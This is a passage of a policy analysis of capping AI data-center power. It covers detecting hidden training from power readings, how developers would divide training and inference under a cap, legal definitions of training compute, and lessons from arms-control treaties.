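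An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

### Operators who try to hide

All four studies also measured detection rates when an operator disguises training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right about 95 percent of the time on most kinds of disguise it had not seen before, and 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest ones. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the four kinds they tested. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule that looks for the optimizer update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

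At the simulated facility meter, the most successful disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. But a training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can combine many recordings. Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from each recording and raised an alarm only when the total passed a much stricter limit. They did this because a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per recording would produce about three false alarms a day, over 288 recordings. Their method produced 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, and caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day.

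The remaining 13 percent would need much more computing to stay concealed. In small experiments, the disguise required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. An operator under a power cap cannot make up for this by drawing more power, so a run that needs 21 days at the capped site would take about 40. But the experiments used a model with 30 million parameters, and the increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

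### Inference that looks like training

A regular rhythm in power use can also come from harmless work. Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference in which requests arrived in regular bursts, 0.9 times a second. Three classifiers had perfectly separated training from ordinary inference, but all three labeled every recording of these bursts as training. They made nearly the same error with a repetitive program unrelated to AI and with the regular cycling of a chip's own power controller. A more sensitive meter would not solve this, because if two kinds of work produce the same power readings, any method that uses only those readings must treat them alike.

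Inference can also use power in a regular cycle outside simulations. A company that summarizes a large archive has no users to wait for, so it can keep a fixed number of requests running at all times. When Wang and colleagues measured this kind of workload, the requests started together and finished at about the same time, and the next group then started together. The power use repeated with a period close to the average time per request. If the answers are short enough, that period could fall within the range of the facility-level search. Kimpson and colleagues expect that servers that only process prompts may have a similar cycle.

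Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained on examples of disguised training caught all the hidden runs in one test, but it also labeled every recording of ordinary prompt processing as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4 percent of cases but missed one of the hidden runs completely. A verifier who wants to miss few hidden runs may therefore have to investigate many honest companies, especially those that do bulk inference.

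### Rollouts and asynchronous training

Reinforcement learning is harder for all these methods to classify, because most of the chip time can go to rollouts, which are attempts at tasks that the model generates by inference. None of the four studies lists rollouts among its workloads.

| Study | Training covered | Inference covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Ordinary training and fine-tuning on up to 8 GPUs | Text, image and speech models, without many simultaneous users |
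| Gargiulo and Kulp | Three kinds of fine-tuning on one GPU | Processing of prompts, without generating any tokens |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated synchronous training, with a side test of asynchronous training | Simulated service with irregular requests |
| Kimpson | Fine-tuning of one small model on one GPU | Prompt processing and token generation with that model |

In the side test, one of the three classifiers caught every simulated asynchronous run, while the others caught 59 and 47 percent. These runs still consisted of iterations, though their timing was less regular. Kimpson and colleagues exclude training without synchronous iterations from their claims.

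A chip that generates rollouts runs a model with fixed parameters. It performs no backward pass or optimizer update, and it does not stop every second to exchange results with thousands of other chips. A detector that labels this computation "inference" is correct, but the rollouts then pass as permitted work even though their only purpose is to train the next version of the model. Checking against a declaration does not help much either, because if the operator generates rollouts with the same model and software it has declared for serving, the chip's current may well match the recordings.

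Whether a verifier could notice training updates in a site's power use depends on where the updates run. If a large site followed the smaller Cantonese model's schedule, each step would take 462 seconds, with the updates in the last minute and a half. A five-minute recording could then contain only inference, but a verifier who watched all day would have a good chance of noticing the updates. If the updates ran at another site, as they did for Cursor's overseas clusters, the verifier would have no updates to notice.

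Rollouts might have a different power pattern from serving users. The requests in one step can arrive all at once, as *RL in the Wild* (2025) points out, whereas users' requests arrive gradually. But requests for other bulk inference can also arrive all at once, so this pattern would not identify training.

A more promising sign of training is the delivery of new parameters, because the chips generating answers may pause partway through to receive them. According to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), the chips then reprocess the unfinished text before they continue. At a large site, each update could appear as a dip in power followed by a burst, and an ordinary service has little reason to load a new model every few minutes. Nobody has tested whether a meter would show this pattern. It would also be absent when a company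 trains on its customers' conversations and replaces the model only every few hours.

The measurements needed for such a test can be made. Sharma and colleagues at Nvidia recorded the power use of up to 80 H100s during reinforcement learning, reading each chip five times a second. They wanted to save energy, and lowering the clock speeds cut energy use by up to 28 percent with almost no loss of speed. Their results suggest that verifiers face a further complication, because software that adjusts clock speeds during a run changes the power pattern while the work stays the same. Recordings made before the software was installed may therefore no longer match.

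Until someone records rollouts and compares them with ordinary service, a government that exempts whatever a detector labels as inference should expect to exempt rollouts too. For Beam, this would exempt more than half of the chip time spent on pretraining and reinforcement learning, even if the detector caught all of the pretraining and every update.

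## What operators would cut under a cap

The most damaging flaw of a power cap is that it lets the operator decide what to switch off. The government wants less frontier training, but the operator may prefer to keep training and switch off inference for the public.

### How developers divide their computing

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, research took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

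The even split covers only the 1.9 GW that OpenAI rents for itself, but Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this inference would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's computing, and at most 50 percent. With 25 percent added, inference would make up 60 percent of the total.

The available figures for other developers are in dollars. Epoch AI took Anthropic's from press reports and those of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their IPO documents.

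| Company | Period | Research computing | Inference computing | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Spending is only a rough guide to power use, since companies pay different prices for the same chips. Epoch AI also estimated the inference cost in the Anthropic row from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40 percent.

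Anthropic published newer accounts in October 2026 in its S-1, the filing that US companies make before they sell shares to the public. These don't show how it divides its computing between training and inference, because the compute costs that Lorica (2026) discusses in *Anthropic's IPO* include both training new models and serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) add in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing and bring in more than 40 percent of its revenue. A regulator who wanted to know how a company divided its power would need to demand more detailed figures than investors get.

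### Sharing out a 30 percent cut

Suppose a law cuts OpenAI's 1.9 GW by 30 percent, to 1.33 GW. The company has to give up 0.57 GW and can take it from either training or inference.

| Choice | Research | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 0.95 GW | 0.95 GW |
| Protect research | 0.95 GW | 0.38 GW (down 60%) |
| Cut both equally | 0.665 GW (down 30%) | 0.665 GW (down 30%) |
| Protect inference | 0.38 GW (down 60%) | 0.95 GW |

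All three choices comply with the cap. The company could also comply by cutting inference by 80 percent, to 0.19 GW, which would leave 1.14 GW for research, a fifth more than before the law took effect.

If research uses a share s of a company's power and a cap cuts total power by a fraction c, inference has to fall by c / (1 − s) to maintain research, or research has to fall by c / s to maintain inference. For Anthropic's 2025 split, a 30 percent cut means 76 percent less inference or 50 percent less research. Under the same cut, MiniMax's research would have to shrink by 11 percent and Z.ai's by 27 percent even if both companies stopped serving users altogether. A cap therefore restrains research most reliably at companies with few users. The leading developers run large public services, so they have more inference to cut in order to protect research.

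Even if OpenAI protected inference, as a government might hope, a frontier training run could survive. Final training runs have taken less than a quarter of research computing, which here means at most 0.24 GW. The company could keep all of that and cut its experiments by 80 percent, from 0.71 to 0.14 GW. Losing so many experiments would probably slow the development of later models, which would be of some use to the government. But the company would still produce its next model, and if it put all of the remaining 0.38 GW of research power into a run of 10^26 operations, the run would take less than six days.

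The company can also reduce the loss by running more research at night, when users need less power. Suppose users need the full 0.95 GW for twelve hours a day and half of it for the other twelve. If the company meets that demand in full, research gets 0.38 GW by day and 0.855 GW by night, an average of 0.62 GW. Research then loses 35 percent of its power instead of 60 percent. A company that already trains at night has less to gain from this.

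### Competition favors training

A developer that stops training while its rivals continue will soon be selling a worse model. Spreading a large run over several years is a poor alternative. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in its 2024 series *Compute in America* that a developer facing a run longer than about 14 months would do better to wait and start with newer chips and software.

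Anthropic seems to see its own position this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if this fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to give up customers before research.

It could also afford to do so for a while. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The money would last more than three years at that rate. Investors might provide more, since Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier computing. But investors lend against future revenue, so they might provide less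 to a company that had just turned away most of its customers.

The computing shortage of early 2026 gives some idea of what companies do when computing is scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, signaled that he would rather lose customers for a time than buy too much computing. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* reports that OpenAI shelved its video generator Sora, in part to free up computing. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said the company is passing up opportunities because it lacks processing power, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*.

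In these cases, users and products got less computing, but none of the accounts shows that training got the chips instead. OpenAI may have moved Sora's share to customers who pay more, and Amodei was talking about how much computing to buy rather than how to divide it.

### Revenue favors inference

Inference brings in the money that pays for the chips, including those used for training. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and expects about $448 billion in spending commitments to come due before the end of 2030. Most of the revenue depends on how much customers use, and long-term contracts secure only part of it. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments could badly squeeze the company's margins if demand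 slows.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the filing. If a cap had reduced inference by 60 percent and revenue had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have taken in $6.8 billion, less than its computing bill. The real loss would be smaller, because the company would drop its least profitable uses first and charge more for the rest. It might also avoid part of the bill if the law released it from contracts for power it could no longer use.

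Customers can also leave quickly. Axios reports that when Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Ojha describes a leaked OpenAI memo that called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing a "strategic misstep" that led to throttling and poor reliability. The memo indicates that OpenAI saw spare inference capacity as a way to win customers, though it is weak evidence about Anthropic because it comes from a rival.

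Anthropic's next moves fit this reading well. It rented all of Colossus 1, a 300 MW data center in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI. According to *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute*, Anthropic announced the deal together with higher usage limits for its coding product and an end to peak-hour reductions for many subscribers. TMTPost reports that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion for short-term computing, at a much higher price than similar capacity under multi-year agreements. A source Axios describes as familiar with the matter says Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours. Anthropic therefore put users ahead of training at the busiest times, though it may simply have run the training later.

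MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect scarcity to push companies further toward inference. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and the resulting slowdown in construction will make training more expensive. MacCarthy and Klaus describe the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as a prisoner's dilemma, where each spends enormous sums on training because the other does. They argue that if scarcity makes a rival's next model less likely to take away customers, both companies can train less and use their computing for inference, "which is where the revenue is in any case". They also point out that Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, Fable 5, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools.

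A common cap limits how much each company can compute, but either can still gain on the other by moving power from inference to research. This incentive weakens only if the extra training helps too little to justify the lost sales. A cap in one country would also leave foreign rivals free to train, which would give the capped companies another reason to protect research.

The shortage so far doesn't show which pressure is stronger, because the companies were still growing. No leading developer has yet had to choose what to cut after losing 30 percent of its power overnight. OpenAI's shift toward inference in 2025 doesn't show that it would favor users under a cap, because its power for research grew too. Even if all of its 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 had served research, the 0.95 GW that did so a year later would be an increase of more than half.

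IFP judged in 2024 that a roughly balanced split between training and inference was the most economically efficient, though it considered the future division highly uncertain. If that is right, a company would lose by moving far from balance, so it would probably cut some of both. It would most likely cut low-paying users and speculative experiments first, and its best customers and next frontier run last. The cap would then reduce research overall, but the run that most worried the government would be among the last things cut.

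### Taking power from everyone else

Under a national cap, the leading developers might not have to cut much. Epoch AI's study of frontier labs estimates that the five developers with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest probably serves smaller language-model companies, people who run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and work in biology, robotics and social media recommendation systems. Suppose the leading developers held half of a country's AI power and the government cut the total by 30 percent. The developers could keep all of their power if everyone else lost 60 percent of theirs.

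Large developers would outbid small companies for computing power. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A large developer can sign a contract for several years, while a small company that rents by the hour has to pay the new price or go without. A cap on each site would not necessarily protect the small company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a cloud company would often decide first which tenants to keep.

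How much the public would lose under a cap depends on what people use AI for. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, counting those sold by the end of 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens per second with a large open-weight model when handling ordinary requests. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, as in long coding sessions, they could generate only 500 million, because each output token then takes far more computation. The paper estimates possible demand from the world's programmers at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second.

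If a cap removed 60 percent of this capacity, the chips could still serve 8 billion tokens per second on ordinary requests, twice the upper estimate of demand. On the longest requests, they could serve 200 million, which only just meets the lower estimate. Epoch AI stresses how uncertain these numbers are, and the chips make up only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing. But the gap between the two cases is so large that people who ask a chatbot short questions would probably notice a cap much less than people who rely on agents.

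Access to the largest models would then depend on who could pay the higher prices. Epoch AI expects those models to go to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones. A bank's programmers might therefore keep a model that a university department could no longer afford, even if the department's work was more valuable to the public.

Scientists have more to lose from a cap than they did a year ago. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25 percent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17 percent of preprints acknowledge language models, almost as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These figures suggest that a cap would affect a large and growing part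 of science, though they don't measure how much it would suffer, because an acknowledgment may mean anything from a corrected paragraph to a new proof. Little of the affected work involves building frontier models.

### How far cheaper inference makes up for the loss

Many of these losses may be temporary because inference is quickly becoming cheaper. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports Epoch AI research suggesting that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Users who are satisfied with today's large models may soon get the same performance from small ones that use a fraction of the power.

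The chips are improving too. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic inference rose 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains why the first figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The 4.6-fold figure measures what the chips could do, so it does not mean that companies gave inference a larger share of their computing.

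Dividing the two figures gives 1.77, so for the same peak arithmetic speed, the chips could do 77 percent more agentic inference than a year before. Operations per joule also rise by about 40 percent a year, and together the two gains give about 2.5 times as much inference per megawatt. Within a year, that would make up for a 60 percent cut. A capped company would probably need longer, because the worldwide gain came from a stock of chips that had more than doubled, while the company would have to retire working chips to make room for better ones.

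This remedy is limited because demand for inference is growing faster than supply, by about tenfold a year against 3.4-fold in Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026. Users might get as much inference as before the cap and still have far less than they want.

More efficient inference also benefits the developers' own research, because the same megawatts produce more rollouts. Their researchers are heavy users of inference themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently about doubled each month. If this growth continues under a cap, the company will have to choose whether to give the same inference capacity to its customers or its own researchers. Efficiency gains reduce the harm to users only to the extent that the operator passes them on.

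### Reserving scarce power for training

Governments, too, might favor training over inference. In its 2024 study, IFP projected that AI data centers worldwide could need over 130 GW more power by 2030, while forecasts had US generation growing by only 30 GW, much of it unsuitable for data centers. IFP suggested that US policymakers might therefore try to allocate new power to training instead of inference, to keep advanced AI development in the country.

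IFP was writing about a shortage of power plants, not a cap for safety, and presented the idea as an option for policymakers rather than a firm recommendation. But a cap creates the same shortage on purpose. A government worried about losing its lead would have the same reason to reserve the remaining power for training, and could defend this as protecting a strategic industry. In the OpenAI example, such a rule would require the company to keep its 0.95 GW for research and take the whole cut from the power that serves its users.

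A national cap could have a similar effect without any such rule, because a company could serve its users from sites in countries without a cap. If OpenAI moved all its inference abroad, it could use the full 1.33 GW at home for research, 40 percent more than before the cap.

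## Whether ignoring the use of power prevents relabeling

A power cap applies regardless of how the power is used, so the operator can still protect its training but gains nothing by lying about what its chips are doing. If a rule restricted only training, a false report could be worth billions of dollars to the operator.

### What a false report is worth

Suppose a government wants less training at the 100 MW site and can choose between two rules. A training limit would allow 30 MW of training and any amount of inference. A power cap would allow 70 MW in total. The operator wants to train as much as it can.

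Under the training limit, the operator can train with 70 MW and report 40 MW of that as inference. The meter reads 100 MW either way, so an inspector needs other evidence to check the report. Under the power cap, the site may draw 70 MW regardless of what the operator calls the work.

Relabeling pays under the training limit if

B > p × F

where B is the value of the extra training to the operator, p is the chance that an inspector discovers it, and F is the penalty. Under the power cap, B is zero because a false label does not buy any extra power. Relabeling then doesn't pay even if nobody checks.

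The European Union's AI Act does not limit training, but its fines show how large a real penalty might be. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Suppose hidden training would earn such a company an extra $3.4 billion, or 5 percent of its annual revenue.

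| Chance of discovery | Expected fine at 3 percent of revenue | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 10% | $0.2 billion | $34 billion |

The 3 percent fine would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which might cost a developer more than the fine. But a model that wins customers from a rival could also be worth much more than 5 percent of revenue.

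The power cap removes the motive to relabel training as inference because it permits most of the training that an operator would have lied about. An honest operator trains with 30 MW under the training limit, but it may use all 70 MW for training under the cap. Which rule leads to less training depends on how well inspectors can enforce the training limit.

Take an operator that cares only about training and does not fear the fine. Under the training limit, it secretly trains with all 100 MW. If inspectors have a chance p of discovering this at once and forcing it back to 30 MW, it trains with an average of

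30 × p + 100 × (1 − p) MW

This equals the 70 MW that the cap allows when p, the chance that inspectors discover the training, is 43 percent. The cap is the stricter rule when p is lower, and the training limit is stricter when p is higher. The training limit also does not restrict genuine inference.

In simulations, a single meter outside the building detected at least 87 percent of disguised training runs within a day, but nobody has shown that a meter can detect reinforcement learning rollouts. The case for the power cap is therefore strongest when much of the training is reinforcement learning.

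### Legal definitions of training compute

A training limit also has to define training, and existing laws show how difficult that is. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act, that total includes all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

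This definition depends on the developer's intentions and on when the work happens. It does not settle how to count the answers that Cursor's model wrote for customers, because they came from a deployed version but helped to train the next one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. The Commission exempts computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

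Suppose a developer spends 10^25 operations generating data and 9 × 10^23 training a model on it. If the developer keeps the data private, the total is 1.09 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, only the 9 × 10^23 training operations count. The same computation can therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of about 12, depending on whether the data are published. Few companies may want to avoid the threshold this way, because publishing would also give the data to competitors.

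The guidelines exempt several other kinds of work:

- training a parent model whose outputs a smaller model learns from, although the parent has a count of its own
- training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
- experiments that improve the final run only through what the researchers learned from them

There are good reasons for these exemptions. For example, a developer can hardly say how much of a failed experiment to attribute to each later model. But each exemption also gives developers an incentive to label more of their work as exempt.

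Under the guidelines, fine-tuning by the original developer counts as part of the same model's development, even after release. An independent company that fine-tunes the model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Inspectors may therefore have to find out whether the company doing the fine-tuning was working on behalf of the original developer.

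The guidelines' instructions for counting training compute do not mention reinforcement learning. Rollouts probably count as private synthetic data for the threshold of 10^25 operations. But for the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, which seems to exclude rollouts. The same model can therefore have two different amounts of training compute under the same guidelines.

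*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposed a different boundary. It would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs tailored to the model's current state. It would exclude computation used to generate synthetic data that could also train other models, whether or not the developer publishes that data.

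Erben and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero's play against itself as an example of inference that should count. Searching for one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have missed 99.8 percent of the computation. But when a language model writes answers that another model rates for later training, they would not count most of the computation, because they treat it as producing reusable data. To apply their rule, an inspector has to judge how useful the data would be to some other model.

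California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). The law does not mention synthetic data or specify whether reinforcement learning includes the rollouts or only the updates.

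For some models, whether the law applies depends on whether rollouts are counted. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning updates. Without rollouts, the total is 8 × 10^25. If the developer generates 5.7 times as many rollouts as it trains on, as in the wasteful step that Gao and colleagues observed, the rollouts add 5.7 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to 1.37 × 10^26.

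| Definition | Synthetic data | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 111 | Counts | Counts | Not named |
| Commission guidelines, 10^25 threshold | Counts if private, including discarded samples | Counts if the original developer does it | Not named, but rollouts probably count as private data |
| Proposal by Erben and colleagues | Does not count if other models could use it | Counts | Counts, including self-play |
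| SB 53 | Not named | Counts | Counts, but rollouts are not named |

California has to review its definition of a covered model every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider in its first recommendations, due by January 1, 2027, including whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports but does not forbid any training run, so a developer gains little by staying just below the threshold. If the law limited training, developers would gain far more from uncertainty about which models are covered.

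Erben and colleagues expect the problem to persist because every new definition encourages developers to find training methods that meet its wording but evade its purpose. A power cap avoids these questions because it counts every watt equally, whether the power is used to train a model, generate a sample that is discarded or answer a customer.

### What inspectors need to see

Even with a clear definition, inspectors would need information that developers guard closely. Erben and colleagues recommend estimating each model's training compute twice, once from the number of chips, their speed, utilization and hours of use, and once from the size of the model and the amount of training data. If the two estimates differ widely, the regulator would ask for more details, such as the model's architecture and training methods.

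This check would catch only large falsehoods. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in 23 cases where both were available. The Commission's guidelines also accept an error of 30 percent either way, so a developer that used 10^25 operations could report 7.7 × 10^24 and stay within the margin. Cloud companies could provide independent records, but Erben and colleagues expect some to resist because the records might compromise their clients' confidentiality. A determined developer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size.

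An inspector can enforce a power cap with a meter on the feed cable, without seeing code, training data or model parameters. Hourly averages reveal roughly how fast the site can compute, but very little about the work. This matters most between rival states, because an inspector who could read a laboratory's training logs might learn how to build its next model. An intelligence agency may want to hide even its computing speed, but for companies this seems to be a minor secret, since OpenAI publishes its own total.

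### Counting warheads by the type of missile

Nuclear arms negotiators faced a similar choice between counting what a missile carried and counting what it could carry. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. According to the United States Department of State's *START Treaty*, the parties agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that many. A missile with an agreed number of ten counted as ten warheads even if it carried six. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links these rules to the technical difficulty of verification.

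The rule stopped a country from declaring a light load and quietly adding warheads later. For a new type of missile, the number was at least the most warheads it had carried in a flight test. Many new types also had a minimum based on what they could lift:

minimum = 0.4 × (throw-weight) / (weight of the lightest warhead tested)

Throw-weight is roughly the payload a missile can deliver. The parties divided 40 percent of it by the weight of the missile's lightest tested warhead and rounded the result down. If a missile could throw 2,000 kg and its lightest tested warhead weighed 150 kg, the result was 5.3, so the missile counted as carrying at least five warheads, even if the country had tested it with only three.

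A country could lower the number of warheads counted on some existing missiles, but for types other than the American Minuteman III, it could subtract at most four per missile. If it subtracted more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one. The parties accepted a lower number when the owner had made a physical change that would be hard to reverse.

The treaty still needed inspections, because some missiles could physically carry more warheads than their agreed number. It worked well enough for both countries to complete the required reductions in 2001. But its counting rules distorted the totals by counting a bomber as a single warhead if it carried nuclear bombs or short-range missiles but no long-range cruise missiles. A hundred such bombers with 16 bombs each would have counted as 100 warheads instead of 1,600. This gave both countries a reason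 to keep more of their weapons on bombers, although bombers are slower than missiles and so less useful for a surprise attack.

Counting by capacity also penalized a country that actually carried fewer warheads than it could. While negotiating the Moscow Treaty of 2002 with Russia, the United States rejected rules requiring it to destroy missiles or warheads it had taken out of service. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that it wanted the freedom to return warheads to its forces later. START I had been designed to make returning them difficult.

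The 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) counted the warheads actually on the missiles, so inspectors had to examine the front ends of individual missiles, with covers over the warheads to protect secrets. Bombers still counted as one warhead each, however many they carried. A critic argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* that because of this discount the treaty might not reduce the number of deployed warheads at all.

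A power cap can likewise limit either capacity or use. If it limits only the power a site draws, an operator can install 200 MW of chips, run half of them and switch on the rest if the agreement collapses. A government could prevent this by counting the full size of the grid connection, as START I counted the full load of a missile. That rule would penalize operators who keep spare capacity for busy hours or equipment failures.

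The comparison with START I understates the harm of overcounting under a power cap. Any warhead that START I might have overcounted was still a nuclear weapon, so the parties lost little of value by counting too many. Most of the power that a cap counts is put to harmless uses, so overcounting restricts people who had nothing to do with frontier training.

### Counting warships by weight

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of fleets regardless of how the ships were used. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. A ship used the same share of its country's allowance whether it escorted merchant ships or prepared for an invasion, so a country could not get a larger allowance by calling its ships defensive.

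The treaty ended an expensive race to build battleships. The three largest navies scrapped or canceled dozens of them, including several already under construction, and the race did not resume until the treaty system collapsed in the 1930s.

Competition moved to ships that the totals left out. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. All five navies soon built cruisers at or near that size, which had been unusual before the treaty. The treaty also defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller carrier, the *Ryūjō*, that would not count toward its allowance. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty counted smaller carriers too and limited the total tonnage of cruisers for Britain, the United States and Japan.

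The treaty also measured ships' weight without their fuel, so designers could add fuel capacity for long voyages while using less of the allowance. They saved weight wherever they could. Britain put all the main guns of two battleships in front of the bridge so that the heavy armor had less to cover. Italy and Japan built cruisers that weighed well over 10,000 tons and declared them compliant. The treaty did not provide for inspectors to weigh the ships.

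Operators would respond to a power cap much as navies responded to limits on ship weight. They would use more efficient chips, as navies used lighter hulls, and would invest in any uncapped category of data center, as navies invested in cruisers. A power cap is easier to check, because an inspector can measure megawatts continuously, while foreign navies had to estimate a ship's weight from its dimensions and from intelligence.

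### AI or ordinary computing

A cap on AI data centers has to define which computing counts as AI, and operators can exploit that definition. An operator with no reason to label training as inference may still benefit from labeling AI computing as ordinary cloud computing. Suppose the 100 MW site has a separate 30 MW hall that supposedly hosts websites and databases. If the hall actually contains AI chips, the company has 130 MW of AI computing under a 100 MW cap.

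Whether a data center runs AI or ordinary computing is easier to check than whether it runs training or inference, because AI and ordinary computing need different machines. Ordinary processors are so much slower at AI that a hall full of them would hardly help a frontier developer. At the 49 kW that Meta's engineers budget per rack, 30 MW of AI chips would fill about 600 racks. An inspector can recognize these racks by sight, and the operator cannot remove them overnight, though it could switch the same chips from inference to training within minutes.

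The check fails if the law exempts AI chips that do other work, such as simulating weather or rendering images for films. An operator could then claim that its chips were running weather simulations, and inspectors would again have to determine what the chips were doing.

Under START I, newer types of non-nuclear long-range cruise missile carried by bombers counted as nuclear unless inspectors could distinguish them from nuclear ones. Under a similar rule, all the power that feeds AI chips would count toward the cap, and only halls without AI chips would be exempt.

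Ignoring the use of power would make the cap even less selective. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 operations to predict the weather is not a general-purpose AI model, but the cap would restrict its training as much as a chatbot's. The government would have to accept this or take the use of power into account, which would make relabeling possible again.

Operators can also relabel computing power as cooling power. Suppose a cap allows 100 MW of IT power, and a site draws 120 MW in total. If the site uses 1.2 times as much power as its computers, the computers draw 100 MW and the site complies. If the operator reports that ratio but the real one is 1.1, the computers draw 109 MW, and the operator has passed off 9 MW of computing as cooling. The government can prevent this by capping the power of the whole facility.

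### One site or several

A cap may exempt small sites to spare universities and ordinary businesses. If it applies only above 10 MW, a company can replace a 100 MW site with eleven sites of about 9 MW. Each could power roughly 8,300 H100-equivalents. These sites would be poorly suited to a large synchronous training run, but they could serve users or generate rollouts.

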